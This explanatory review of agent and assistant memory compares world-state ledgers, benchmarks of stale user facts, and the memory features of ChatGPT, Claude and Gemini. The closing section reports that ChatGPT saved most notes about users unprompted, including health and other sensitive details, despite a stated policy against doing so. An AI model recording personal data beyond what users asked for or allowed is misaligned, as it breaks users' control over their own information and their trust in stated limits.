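| Qwen 3.8 Max | 81.3 | 73.8 | 41.0 | 58.9 | 16.9 | 47.4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 75.2 | 57.4 | 39.2 | 49.4 | 14.3 | 32.3 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 74.4 | 58.0 | 39.5 | 52.2 | 15.9 | 46.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 73.5 | 62.7 | 31.5 | 41.4 | 14.5 | 42.3 |
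| GPT 5.6 Luna | 73.4 | 54.3 | 18.2 | 35.2 | 15.6 | 40.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.9 | 54.6 | 37.7 | 54.3 | 14.8 | 59.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.4 | 51.2 | 23.8 | 54.7 | 22.5 | 39.7 |
| GLM 5.3 | 69.2 | 51.6 | 17.4 | 27.6 | 8.7 | 23.2 |

The table omits the strongest models of late 2026, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the scores. In the easiest version, which supplies the objects and the possible actions, models passed an average of 68% of the causal checks. When they had only a map and had to create everything else, they passed 36%. Scores also fell from one round to the next. DeepSeek met 91% of the requirements in the first round of the easiest version and 59% in the last round of the hardest.

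Chen and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly in how well they capture order and causality. However, a causal check also fails if either event is missing. If a model enters 75% of events and its omissions are independent, both events in a pair will be present only about 56% of the time, which is close to most models' scores for order and causes. Much of the weakness may therefore come from leaving out steps like the handover rather than from putting events in the wrong order.

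On the deduction track, models did far better when they had the exact rules. Without feedback, the best score was 72 with detailed rules, but no model scored above 15 when the description left out details such as the numbers. Models were better at naming which rules would take effect (28 to 50) than at giving the resulting values. This test partly measures guessing, since a model without feedback can't discover the missing numbers.

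Feedback also largely stopped errors from building up. With the vaguer rules and no feedback, the average score fell from 27 at the start to 4 at the end. With feedback, it fell only from 43 to 39. Even with feedback, predictions for 48 time units ahead scored only about 15. A model can represent the present fairly well while its forecasts are mostly wrong, which is a good reason to keep forecasts out of the record of current facts.

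### Separating rules, facts and predictions

*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces E-Ledger, a system that keeps track of the state of the world for agents working in company databases. In these databases, one change can trigger others that the software doesn't report. E-Ledger separates three kinds of information.

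- World knowledge consists of rules about how the software behaves, such as "assigning a laptop to somebody raises its priority".
- The current state consists of facts about the task in hand, each stored with the evidence for it.
- A prediction describes what the agent expects its next action to change.

Suppose an agent has to assign a laptop to Alice, and company policy forbids transferring high-priority equipment. One update cycle would go as follows.

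1. The agent proposes the assignment and predicts that the laptop's owner will change to Alice.
2. A second agent looks in the current state for the facts that the policy depends on, such as the laptop's priority.
3. A program checks the proposal against the policy. It can approve the action, ask for more information or block it, and the language model can't overrule it. Here it approves.
4. The database makes the change and reports success, but doesn't mention that the priority has gone up.
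5. A third agent updates the current state. It records Alice as the owner because the database confirmed it, and records the higher priority because a known rule implies it. It also flags anything that is unclear or contradictory.

In short,

new state = update(old state, action, response, known rules)

The prediction isn't one of the inputs, so nothing becomes a recorded fact just because the agent expected it. The system keeps the prediction to compare with what happened. If the agent now proposes transferring the laptop to somebody else, the program will block the transfer because the laptop has high priority. If the system lacked the rule about priorities, its record would be wrong and the program would approve a forbidden transfer.

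E-Ledger starts without such rules. A companion method, WorldAbduct, searches practice runs for signs of hidden changes, proposes rules that would explain them, and tests those rules in a fresh copy of the environment. In one case, it proposed that the software raised the cost of items above $10,000. Tests with cheaper items disproved this and showed that the software changed an item's cost when somebody created the item. Of 64 such investigations, 50 confirmed the original rule, eight led to a revised rule and six were inconclusive. Gao and colleagues checked the 54 facts the system kept and found 49 fully correct and five partly correct.

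They then tested the system on 20 office tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents handled correctly without breaking policy. Declining a task that they couldn't do safely counted as handling it correctly. MemoHarness is a rival method that also learns from practice runs.

| Model | Agent alone | E-Ledger without learned rules | E-Ledger with MemoHarness | E-Ledger with WorldAbduct |
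|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 35% | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Kimi K3 | 20% | 25% | 65% | 70% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35% | 30% | 65% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25% | 50% | 75% | 80% |

Each of the 20 tasks was worth five points, so WorldAbduct beat MemoHarness by only one to three tasks. It beat the agent alone by six to eleven tasks, but running the tasks cost about two to five times as much. The test tasks were new variants of the types used for practice, so many of the same hidden rules probably applied.

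E-Ledger's record and policy checks reduced violations even before it had learned any rules, but they didn't reliably help agents finish the work. The finished GLM system scored 75%. Its score fell to 40% without the learned rules, 65% without the record of the current state, and 70% without the policy program. A version that stored proposed rules without testing them also scored 65%, because some of the rules were too broad or too narrow and led to unsafe actions.

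These results complicate one of Chen and colleagues' conclusions. They ran DeepSeek in a second agent framework, saw almost no change in its maintenance scores, and inferred that a different framework can't make up for a model's weakness in organising events. But Gao and colleagues' framework made a large difference on their tasks, apparently because it gave the models facts about the world that the models couldn't observe.

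### Why more notes can give a worse picture

Many agents keep a looser explicit record, a folder of notes they write for themselves. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, point out that an adequate memory store doesn't help much if the agent fails to reconcile new information with what it has stored.

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) examines how its Claude models use such notes, including while playing the video game Pokémon Red, in which players earn badges by winning important battles. 杨 (2026) compares the models' play in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a Chinese news article about the research. Claude Sonnet 3.7 took notes indiscriminately on battles, items and characters. After 10,000 steps it had 413 files and one badge, many of its notes had quickly become useless, and it was spending its effort searching them. Claude Fable 5 kept only strategies,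 plans and rules it had tested. It had nine files (ten according to Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*) and won four badges. Claude Opus 5.5, which kept its notes short and up to date, finished the game.

The comparison doesn't show how much the notes mattered, because Fable 5 is a much newer and stronger model and would probably have played better with any notes. Bronsdon (2026) describes a more direct test in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*. After the facts had changed, an agent with no memory scored 0.31, while one that only added notes scored 0.21. Giving priority to the newest note didn't help either.

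Extra notes can do harm partly because notes about passing events go out of date, while notes about stable rules mostly don't. Suppose a note about where a character is standing has a 1% chance of becoming false at each step of the game. After 100 steps, the chance that it is still true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An agent that writes down everything it sees will mostly collect notes about passing events.

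Old notes also make the current one harder to find. If Ruth's assistant writes a note each time the bank's status changes, it will soon have notes recording that the bank is waiting, that she has replied, and that the bank is waiting again. A search could return any of the three. Even correct notes are useless if the agent doesn't load them when it needs them. Lorica describes a system that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six notes before it saw which puzzle was next. When a puzzle came back and the right rule was in memory, the system loaded that rule only 40 times out of 154.

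Once a mistake is in the notes, the agent may treat it as a fact. In the Pokémon experiments, Claude wrote down the wrong location for a building and kept making the same mistake because of it. Anthropic's remedy is "dreaming", in which the model reviews its notes and logs while it isn't working on a task. Claude compared the note with the original log, corrected the note, and got past that part of the game. It could make the correction only because the log of events was separate from its conclusions.

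Keeping more notes can help a model on some tasks. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, reports a test with 25 questions about company documents. Claude Opus 5 met 61% of the marking criteria when it could use both search and a wiki, a set of linked notes organised by topic, and 53% with search alone. On another task, where a single document usually held the answer, the wiki made no clear difference. According to 杨, telling a model to write down only its failures made its memory less useful than letting it decide for itself what was important.

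Lorica advises storing what would be hard to rediscover. Ruth's assistant doesn't need a note saying whether she has answered the bank, because it can check the mailbox. If it learns that the bank rejects payment files sent after four o'clock, it should write that down, because the only other way to find out might be another rejected file. But checking again only works for things the assistant can see. If Ruth answers the bank by phone, the mailbox will still show the bank's message as unanswered.

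## Can assistants tell when what they know about a user has stopped being true?

Suppose a user tells her assistant that she loves her daily bike ride to the office. Months later, she mentions that her leg will be in a cast for another six weeks, then asks for the best way to get to the office tomorrow. If the assistant suggests a cycling route, it has remembered that she likes to cycle to work but failed to infer from the cast that she currently can't.

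*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses this as an example of an implicit conflict, in which new evidence invalidates an old memory without explicitly contradicting it. The user never said "I no longer cycle", so the assistant will notice the conflict only if it infers from the cast that the user has stopped cycling.

In a co-referential conflict, the old and new evidence concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for her new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, the new evidence concerns a different attribute but also affects the old one. For example, news that a user is in a cast concerns her health, but it also affects how she gets to work.

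Ruth's move to the university caused both kinds. If she asks the assistant to help with the university's new-starter form, her request conflicts with its note that she works at the hospital. The request also gives reason to doubt the note that she works Monday to Thursday, even if the form doesn't mention hours. An assistant could update her employer but not her hours, and go on misfiling her Friday messages.

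### Withdrawing conclusions when their grounds fail

Researchers worked on this problem long before language models existed. In 1979, Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores each belief with the reasons for it. A reason can list what the system must believe and what it must not believe. The entries for the cyclist might look like this.

| Belief | Holds if the system believes | Unless it believes |
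|---|---|---|
| She cycles to work | She said she cycles to work | She can't ride a bike |
| A cycling route would suit her | She cycles to work | |
| She can't ride a bike | Her leg is in a cast | |

When the system learns about the cast, it concludes that she can't ride a bike. It then withdraws the belief that she cycles to work, and with it the belief that a cycling route would suit her. If it also believes she would like a waterproof jacket because she hikes, it keeps that belief, which doesn't depend on cycling. When the cast comes off, the system restores the beliefs about cycling without anyone having to repeat them.

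Belief revision is a related branch of logic, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson put on a formal footing in 1985. It studies what to give up when new information contradicts existing beliefs. If K is the set of current beliefs and p is the new information, revision takes two steps:

K * p = (K − not-p) + p

The first step removes just enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply p is false. The second adds p and whatever follows from it. Suppose an assistant believes that Ruth works in hospital payroll and that nobody in hospital payroll works on Fridays, and then learns that Ruth works on Fridays. It has to give up one of the two old beliefs, but logic alone doesn't determine which. Under the theory, it should keep the more firmly entrenched one, but the ranking by entrenchment has to come from somewhere else.

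In 1991, Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished revising a belief that was wrong from updating one because the world has changed. A stale memory needs an update. Ruth did work at the hospital in February, and an assistant that erased this couldn't answer questions about her old job.

The classical systems need somebody to write down the connections. The cyclist might also stop riding because of a stolen bike, a new baby or a move to another city, and no programmer could list every possible reason. Language models have learned many of these connections from text, but they don't automatically keep a record of which beliefs depend on which.

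### What the STALE tests found

To see whether language models notice such conflicts, Chao and colleagues had models write 400 pairs of old and new statements, half of them co-referential and half propagated. At least one researcher reviewed each pair. They then turned the two statements in each pair into short conversations and placed them among 48 unrelated ones, making each history about 150,000 tokens long.

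Each scenario comes with three kinds of question, 1,200 in all.

- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still commutes by bike.
- A question with a false assumption takes the old fact for granted. For example, it asks for a new scenic route because the user enjoys cycling to work.
- An unprompted question mentions neither the old fact nor the new one. The user just asks how to get to the office, and the assistant has to take the cast into account.

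The table shows the percentage of questions that some of the systems handled correctly. The first five rows are models that read the conversation history directly. LightMem is an existing memory system, and CUPMem is one that Chao and colleagues built.

| System | Same attribute: direct | Same: false assumption | Same: unprompted | Related attribute: direct | Related: false assumption | Related: unprompted | Overall |
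|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | 4 | 39 | 42 | 3.5 | 23 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 | 1.5 | 42 | 25 | 1.5 | 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 | 0 | 11 | 9.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 1 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 91 | 78 | 32 | 89 | 75 | 43 | 68.0 |

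Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best general model. When the new evidence concerned the same attribute as the old fact, it was right 92% of the time if asked directly whether the fact still held, but only 30% of the time if the question assumed that it did. So it could usually work out that something had changed, but often didn't check unless the question raised the possibility. Nearly every system did worse when the new evidence concerned a related attribute instead.

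Some of the failures on false assumptions are arguably not failures of memory, because the model may be accepting the user's latest statement. A request for a scenic route "since the user enjoys" cycling to work comes after the remark about the cast, so a model could reasonably treat it as newer evidence that her leg has healed. However, Chao and colleagues chose dates on which the cast should still be on, and a careful assistant would at least mention it.

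Models handle changes much better when somebody states them. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) found that leading models scored 100% on artificial histories that announced changes in the form "X is now Y". On 78 less formulaic questions about changed facts, GPT-5.4 scored 92% when it could read the relevant conversations, compared with 15.7% overall on STALE. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-5.4 had only about two conversations to read per question in Patel's test, while STALE's histories contain 50.

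### Finding the new evidence and still using the old

Chao and colleagues looked more closely at LightMem, the strongest of the five existing memory systems they tested. LightMem extracts notes from conversations and retrieves up to 20 of them to answer a question. For direct questions and questions with false assumptions, the retrieved notes included the new evidence 77.5% of the time. When they did, LightMem still failed 56% of the direct questions and 99% of those with false assumptions. For unprompted questions, the notes included the new evidence 68% of the time, and LightMem failed 79% of those cases.

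In one case, a user who had lived in Seattle said she was setting up utilities in Austin. When asked directly, LightMem correctly answered that she had moved. But when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it ranked its old Seattle note first and its best note about Austin tenth, and gave advice about Seattle.

LightMem could have prevented this when the new evidence arrived. It looked up the three most relevant existing notes, which included the outdated one 60.5% of the time. But it identified only 3.3% of those outdated notes as needing an update, or about one for every 50 conflicts. It therefore kept both versions, and the answering model had to choose between them.

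Similarity search is a poor way to choose between an outdated note and the current one, because both can match a question equally well. *StaleBench* (2026) tested it on facts that had changed over time and found that it picked the outdated version 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

*Fortunate Recall* (2026) estimates how much damage this does. If π is the share of questions for which a system retrieves harmful outdated notes, its success rate is

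success rate = (1 − π) × 0.758 + π × 0.060

because answers were correct 75.8% of the time without such notes and 6.0% of the time with them. One memory system, Mem0, retrieved them for 27% of questions, which gives a success rate of 57%. Another retrieved them for 8%, which gives 70%. The actual difference between the two systems was 12 percentage points, close to the 13 that the formula predicts. However, questions that attract outdated notes may be harder anyway, so removing those notes might not help quite as much as the formula suggests.

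Retrieving memories by similarity also works badly when a question doesn't mention the relevant fact. "How do I get to the office?" doesn't resemble a remark about a cast, even though the cast may affect the answer. *Keep It InMind* calls this the "implicit-association blind spot" and argues that a system has to decide in advance which facts should stay available, since the question may not hint that they matter.

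Models that read the whole history don't have to search for notes, but they may have a similar problem. Chao and colleagues measured attention, the weights that determine how much each word draws on earlier words, in two Qwen models. The models attended clearly to both the old and the new conversation when processing the final question, but attended little to the old conversation when processing the new one. They therefore seem to compare the two only when a question makes them relevant, if they compare them at all. This fits the earlier finding that Qwen worked out a user's belief when it was needed instead of keeping a running estimate. However, attention weights don't show what caused an answer, and Chao and colleagues examined at most 20 cases in each group.

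### Deciding what to keep when the evidence arrives

CUPMem does this work when new information comes in, before anyone asks a question.

1. It extracts statements about the user's current situation and files them in slots such as "current health state". Some slots, such as the user's usual way of commuting, can hold only one current value, while others can hold several.
2. It looks for old entries that the news may have made false. It searches the areas the news directly concerns, other areas that common sense suggests it might affect, and, to a limited extent, everything else. News of a cast leads it to check transport as well as health.
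3. A language model decides whether to keep each of these entries, retire it or replace it. If the old value is no longer safe to use but nobody has given a new one, CUPMem marks the current value as unknown.
4. When a question arrives, the system checks what it assumes against these decisions. It answers from current entries and treats retired ones as history.

CUPMem withdraws beliefs much as a truth maintenance system does, but it uses a language model to guess which beliefs are connected, so nobody has to list the connections beforehand.

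CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55.2%. But that lead came entirely from questions with false assumptions, on which CUPMem averaged 76.5% and Gemini 22%. Gemini did better on unprompted questions, scoring 71% to CUPMem's 32% for changes to the same attribute and 55% to 43% for related ones.

CUPMem's design may partly explain this. A question that assumes the user cycles gives the system something specific to check, while a request for directions to the office doesn't. GPT-4o mini is also a weak model by current standards, and a stronger one might make better use of the same entries. In a later test with a Qwen model, *TRACE* (2026) found that CUPMem was right about 86% of the time on the 19 propagated conflicts it finished from one group of 20. The sample is small, and the score combines all three kinds of question, so it doesn't show whether answers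 to the unprompted ones improved.

The checking is expensive too. In the STALE tests, CUPMem cost about 37 cents per history, compared with two cents for LightMem. CUPMem also depends on a fixed list of slots. Chao and colleagues wrote the list without using the test questions, but CUPMem could still miss a change that fits none of the slots.

*MEMOIR* (2026) describes a more cautious approach. The system checks whether to retire an old note only if the new one is very similar in meaning and a simple detector finds signs of contradiction in the wording. It then prompts a language model about the pair in three different ways and retires the old note if at least two of the answers are that the new one replaces it. This should avoid many needless changes, but it would probably miss the cyclist's cast, since the two remarks don't resemble or contradict each other on the surface.

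Both systems keep retired notes instead of deleting them, so they can reverse a mistake and still answer questions about the past. But the way a system presents old versions affects its accuracy. *Ground Truth First* (2026) reports that a model answered 79 of 81 questions correctly when it read a fact's history in ordinary prose, and 72 when it read separate dated versions, because the separate versions reintroduced outdated values.

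Memory systems also have different weaknesses. None of the six tested in *MemConflict* (2026) did best on every kind of conflict. According to scores in *EMIR²* (2026), LangMem was the most accurate of the six on facts that changed over time, at 50%, but the least accurate on what the test calls conditional conflicts, at 16%. MemOS scored 38% on the first kind and 84% on the second.

### When one change affects other facts

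The connections in STALE depend on common sense, whereas Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, in *MEME* (2026), tested cases in which the user states the connection. Suppose Ruth says that her deputy will take over the pension fund if she ever leaves payroll, and later mentions that she has left. An assistant should be able to work out that the deputy now deals with the fund. If she had said instead that her parking space depends on her hospital job, then once she mentions leaving that job, the assistant should realise that it no longer knows where she parks.

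*Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) explains that MEME calls the first kind of task "Cascade" and the second "Absence". Six memory systems averaged 2.9% on Cascade and 1.4% on Absence, although they retrieved unchanged facts adequately. They failed even when a change had to spread only one step. Leaving out the explicit cue in the rules made the tasks even harder.

Better prompts, less irrelevant text and most stronger models didn't close the gap. Only an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 and keeping its notes in files partly closed it, at about 70 times the cost of the basic set-up. A memory system may not be the best option for a history of moderate length. GPT-4.1 mini scored 41% across MEME's six tasks when it simply read the whole history, better than five of the six memory systems.

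### When preferences change

Preferences can be harder to track than facts, because people may not notice that theirs have changed. In *Know Me, Respond to Me*, Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.5, chose the response that suited a user's current profile in only about half of cases.

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) investigated why models make such errors. They simulated 360 users over six months and had life events change some of their preferences. A typical history had about 4,300 turns. Models then chose which of five replies best suited the user. When a preference had changed, one of the wrong replies matched the old preference.

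One simulated user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup, she likes emotional support in the form of stories. Over the next few months, her restaurant burns down, she wins a heritage award, and she announces that she is running for city council. By then she prefers step-by-step plans. When she asks for a confidence boost before a debate, an assistant relying on her old preference would tell her a story.

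The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time. When models got a changed preference wrong, they chose the old one more than a third of the time, compared with a quarter if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Li and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that models fail to update their beliefs about the user.

Their own figures suggest that this explains only a minority of the errors. Models were on average just 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. With much shorter histories, the gap grew to 5.7 points, but accuracy on unchanged preferences was still only 31%.

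The correct answers are also debatable. Running for the council isn't an obvious reason to prefer plans to stories, and the simulated users don't state their new preferences. Human annotators agreed with the intended answer 56–64% of the time. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which Li and colleagues attribute to the outdated replies. Another possible reason is that they kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the history, so any model misled by the same features of the replies would score below chance.

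### What happens as the history grows

Most tests of memory check whether the right information appears in an answer, so an assistant can get full marks even if it also uses something out of date. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, introduce a test called Memora, which penalises this. The score for an answer is

score = max(0, P − λ × (1 − A))

P is the share of current information the answer includes, and A is the share of outdated information it avoids. The weight λ is the number of outdated items divided by the total number of current and outdated items.

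Suppose a good book recommendation should reflect four current preferences and avoid two old ones. An answer that reflects all four current preferences and one old one has P = 1, A = 0.5 and λ = 1/3, so it scores 0.83. An answer that reflects two current preferences and both old ones scores 0.17.

Uddin and colleagues simulated ten users over a week, a month and three months. For six memory systems, the average penalty for using outdated information rose from 18 points after a week to 30 after three months, out of a possible 300 across three kinds of task. For models without a memory system, it fell from 33 points to 18, but only because the longer histories no longer fitted in their context windows, so the models lost much of the outdated information along with the current information.

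The researchers also examined 25 errors on each kind of task, all made by the memory system that did best on that task. Outdated memories caused 16 of the 25 recommendation errors, such as suggesting a historical biography to someone who had moved on to contemporary fiction. On the other tasks, most or all of the errors came from retrieving only part of what the system needed, which forgetting more would not have fixed.

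Patel's experiments point to the same trade-off. His agent rewrites its notes after each conversation, somewhat as commercial assistants now do in the background, and answers from the notes alone. When he limited the notes to 300 characters, only a few sentences, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 77%. Many of the errors came from losing a fact altogether. When asked where Rachel had moved, for example, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her.

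When Patel increased the number of conversations from about two to 48, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 28%. It stayed at 28% when he gave the model 24 times as much room for notes, though with only 25 questions, the test could easily have missed a modest improvement. Training raised a small Qwen model's score only from 7 to 13 correct answers out of 78.

### Why nobody may notice

An assistant's everyday work may not reveal that its memory is poor. *MemAudit* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test first called MEMPROBE, used 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden characteristics such as skills, past experiences and preferences about how an assistant should help. The users revealed these indirectly while asking for help. For example, someone deciding whether to pay off a loan early might show how much she worries about running out of cash.

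Assistants completed about 99.9% of the tasks, and one with no memory did just as well. The researchers then tried to reconstruct the hidden characteristics from what each assistant had stored. On a scale from 0 to 1, three memory systems scored about 0.61 to 0.62 when the researchers could read everything stored. Scores fell to between 0.47 and 0.54 when they could read only the five notes a system retrieved for each characteristic. Preferences about how the assistant should help were the easiest to recover, and one-off experiences were the hardest.

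The hidden characteristics in MemAudit never changed, so it doesn't test whether an assistant notices when its information about a user goes out of date. But it shows why an outdated note could go uncorrected for a long time. Most of Ruth's messages don't depend on which days she works, so her assistant could sort nearly all of them correctly even with the wrong days on file.

### How far the results apply to current assistants

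The models in these tests date from early 2026 or before, and the strongest current ones probably do better. On STALE, the larger of two Qwen3.5 models scored 31.3% and the smaller 14.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro far outscored the smaller Flash-Lite. But *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) reports that making a model larger can make it more or less likely to follow outdated evidence, depending on how large it already is. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, a 2026 review, concludes that agents still can't reliably combine retrieving information, updating it, using it over long periods and selectively forgetting it.

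Simulated users may also make the problem look easier or harder than it is. Uddin and colleagues expect real conversations to be harder, because real people contradict themselves and often don't say when something has changed. But STALE is harder than real life in one respect, because Chao and colleagues removed any conversation that might give a further hint about the change. A real person with a broken leg would probably mention it again, or ask about crutches or taxis.

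Language models graded the answers in several of these tests. For STALE, Chao and colleagues compared the grader's decisions with people's on 240 answers and found 95.8% agreement. The grader accepted only two of the 133 answers that people considered wrong, but it rejected one in six of the good answers to unprompted questions, so scores on those questions may be slightly too low. The check covered answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, but not from CUPMem or the other memory systems. For Memora, agreement was 88.3%.

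These scores don't measure whether an assistant can tell when a temporary change is over. STALE's questions about the cyclist only cover the period when her leg should still be in the cast. An assistant that permanently marked its note about cycling as outdated could get full marks and still recommend taxis long after she had started cycling again.

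## What do deployed assistants record about users, and can users correct it?

Some facts about a user go out of date on a known day. If a user tells an assistant in May that she is flying to Singapore in July, she shouldn't have to tell it in August that the trip is over. In OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT with the 2025 version of its memory answered questions about such facts correctly only about half the time. In June 2026, OpenAI released a version that rewrites its notes about these facts as time passes. Anthropic and Google have also changed what Claude and Gemini remember. All three companies let users correct some of what their assistants have recorded, but the old information may remain elsewhere in the system.

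### From saved notes to "dreaming"

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short notes called saved memories. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT wrote these notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember that the user was travelling to Singapore in July. The notes tended to become outdated. For example, a user back home in California might ask for takeaways still open and get a list of 24-hour restaurants in Singapore.

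In April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a background process called "dreaming", which reads past conversations and chooses what to remember without being asked. (Anthropic uses the same word for the reviews in which Claude corrected its Pokémon notes.) At first, dreaming only supplemented the list of notes. The June 2026 version writes a prose summary with headings such as work, hobbies and travel, and keeps editing it. After a trip, for example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and ChatGPT goes back to recommending restaurants near the user's home. This is an update in Katsuno and Mendelzon's sense, because the summary still records the trip, now as a past event.

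OpenAI compared the versions on three kinds of question.

| Test | What a good answer has to do | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Use a fact from an earlier chat, such as which camera the user owns | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Preferences | Respect a known preference, such as suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Freshness | Allow for the time that has passed, such as by recognising that a trip is over | 52.2% | 75.1% |

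The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* gives all of these scores except the 55.3%, which comes from razomua.media's *ChatGPT Now "Dreams" in the Background*. The 2024 version scored 41.5% on recall and 31.4% on preferences.

OpenAI ran the tests on its own product and explains them only through examples like those in the table, so outsiders can't repeat them. The scores are for paying users' accounts. The freshness test is also easier than the problem of the cyclist with her leg in a cast, because the date is enough to establish that July is over. Ruth's note that she works Monday to Thursday has no end date, so nobody could tell from the date alone that it had become false.

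### Claude and Gemini

Claude's memory has changed in nearly the opposite way. It used to be a single summary of the user's conversations, which Claude rewrote every 24 hours. Claude now saves separate topics while the conversation is still going on, as Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, Claude can use the new date in her next conversation. (Some business customers still have the old version.)

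Each topic is a short file. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who finds her company's old name in one of these files. If she corrects it there, all her later conversations will use the right name. Ruth could correct her working hours in the same way if she thought to look.

Claude doesn't save information about sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics unless the user turns on a setting. With the setting on, it shows a notice each time it saves such information. It never saves criminal history, immigration status, bank account numbers or identity document numbers, even if the user asks it to.

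Gemini users can type in facts for it to remember, such as that they don't own a car, and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how to edit or delete these entries. Gemini also learns from past chats by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes a setting, introduced in January 2026 for some American subscribers, that lets Gemini draw on their Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and search history. This setting is off by default.

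Gemini can therefore draw conclusions from things the user never told it. Google warns that hundreds of photos taken at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume a user loves golf, when he only goes there because he loves his son. He can correct this by typing "I don't like golf".

*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists other known faults. Gemini may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left. It may infer that a user likes heavy metal because she bought concert tickets for her brother, or recommend the sequel to a book she returned the day after buying it. The receipt for the book accurately records the purchase, but Gemini wrongly treats it as evidence that she still has the book.

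Gemini can also overlook corrections. Venkatachary gives the example of a user who says she doesn't usually eat steak and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sources | Chats, saved notes, files and connected apps | Chats and tasks | Chats, saved notes and connected Google apps |
| What users can read | A summary, plus some of the sources behind an answer | Every saved topic | The notes they have saved, plus some of the sources behind an answer |
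| How to correct a mistake | Edit the summary or say so in a chat | Edit the topic or say so in a chat | Edit a saved note or say so in a chat |
| Sensitive subjects | May appear if the user has mentioned them | Not saved unless the user allows it | Aims not to make assumptions unless the user asks |

### What ChatGPT wrote about 65 people

Company pages describe how memory is supposed to work. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had actually written about its users. The researchers recruited 80 self-reported regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each had to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. About a third lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe, and nearly three quarters were men.

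The participants used their right under European data protection law to get a copy of their ChatGPT data, then donated it to the researchers. Dash and colleagues searched the files for messages from the internal tool that writes saved memories, and found 2,050 notes about 65 of the 80 participants. The study therefore covers the older list of notes, not the summaries that dreaming produces.

Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT created 96% of the notes without a request, because only 84 notes (4%) followed a message containing a phrase such as "remember", "save" or "add to memory". The true figure may be somewhat lower, because their search could miss requests worded differently. The search terms they list are all English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. Even if the search missed four requests for each one it found, about 80% of the notes would have been unrequested.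 That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that saved memories relied on strong cues.

The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the notes. It labelled 28% of them as containing personal data, most often names or details of people's economic, social or cultural identity. It labelled 7% as containing information in the categories that European law protects most strictly, such as health or religion, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. About a third of the participants had a note about their health. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators on only 74% of the judgements they checked.

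GPT-4o also labeled 52% of the notes as containing psychological information, though most of these were less intrusive than that term suggests. Nearly three quarters recorded a desire, which included any preference or goal, so a note that somebody wants vegetarian recipes would presumably count. Only 14% recorded an emotion. But some notes were very personal. One described a user's fear of failure when making career decisions, and another described someone who relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors.

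Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the notes about users were directly grounded in what users had said. This figure is the average share of each note's words that also appeared in the user's conversation or in earlier notes about her. It is weak evidence of accuracy, because a false note can consist entirely of words the user typed. Including earlier notes weakens it further, since a note that repeats an old mistake will match the old note. When the researchers compared each note only with the message that triggered it, the overlap was 47%.

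In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each note followed from the same material. It rated 77% of the notes as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. For example, when one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana, and GPT-4o rated that note as weakly supported. Some of the notes rated as unsupported may have been correct, because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to.

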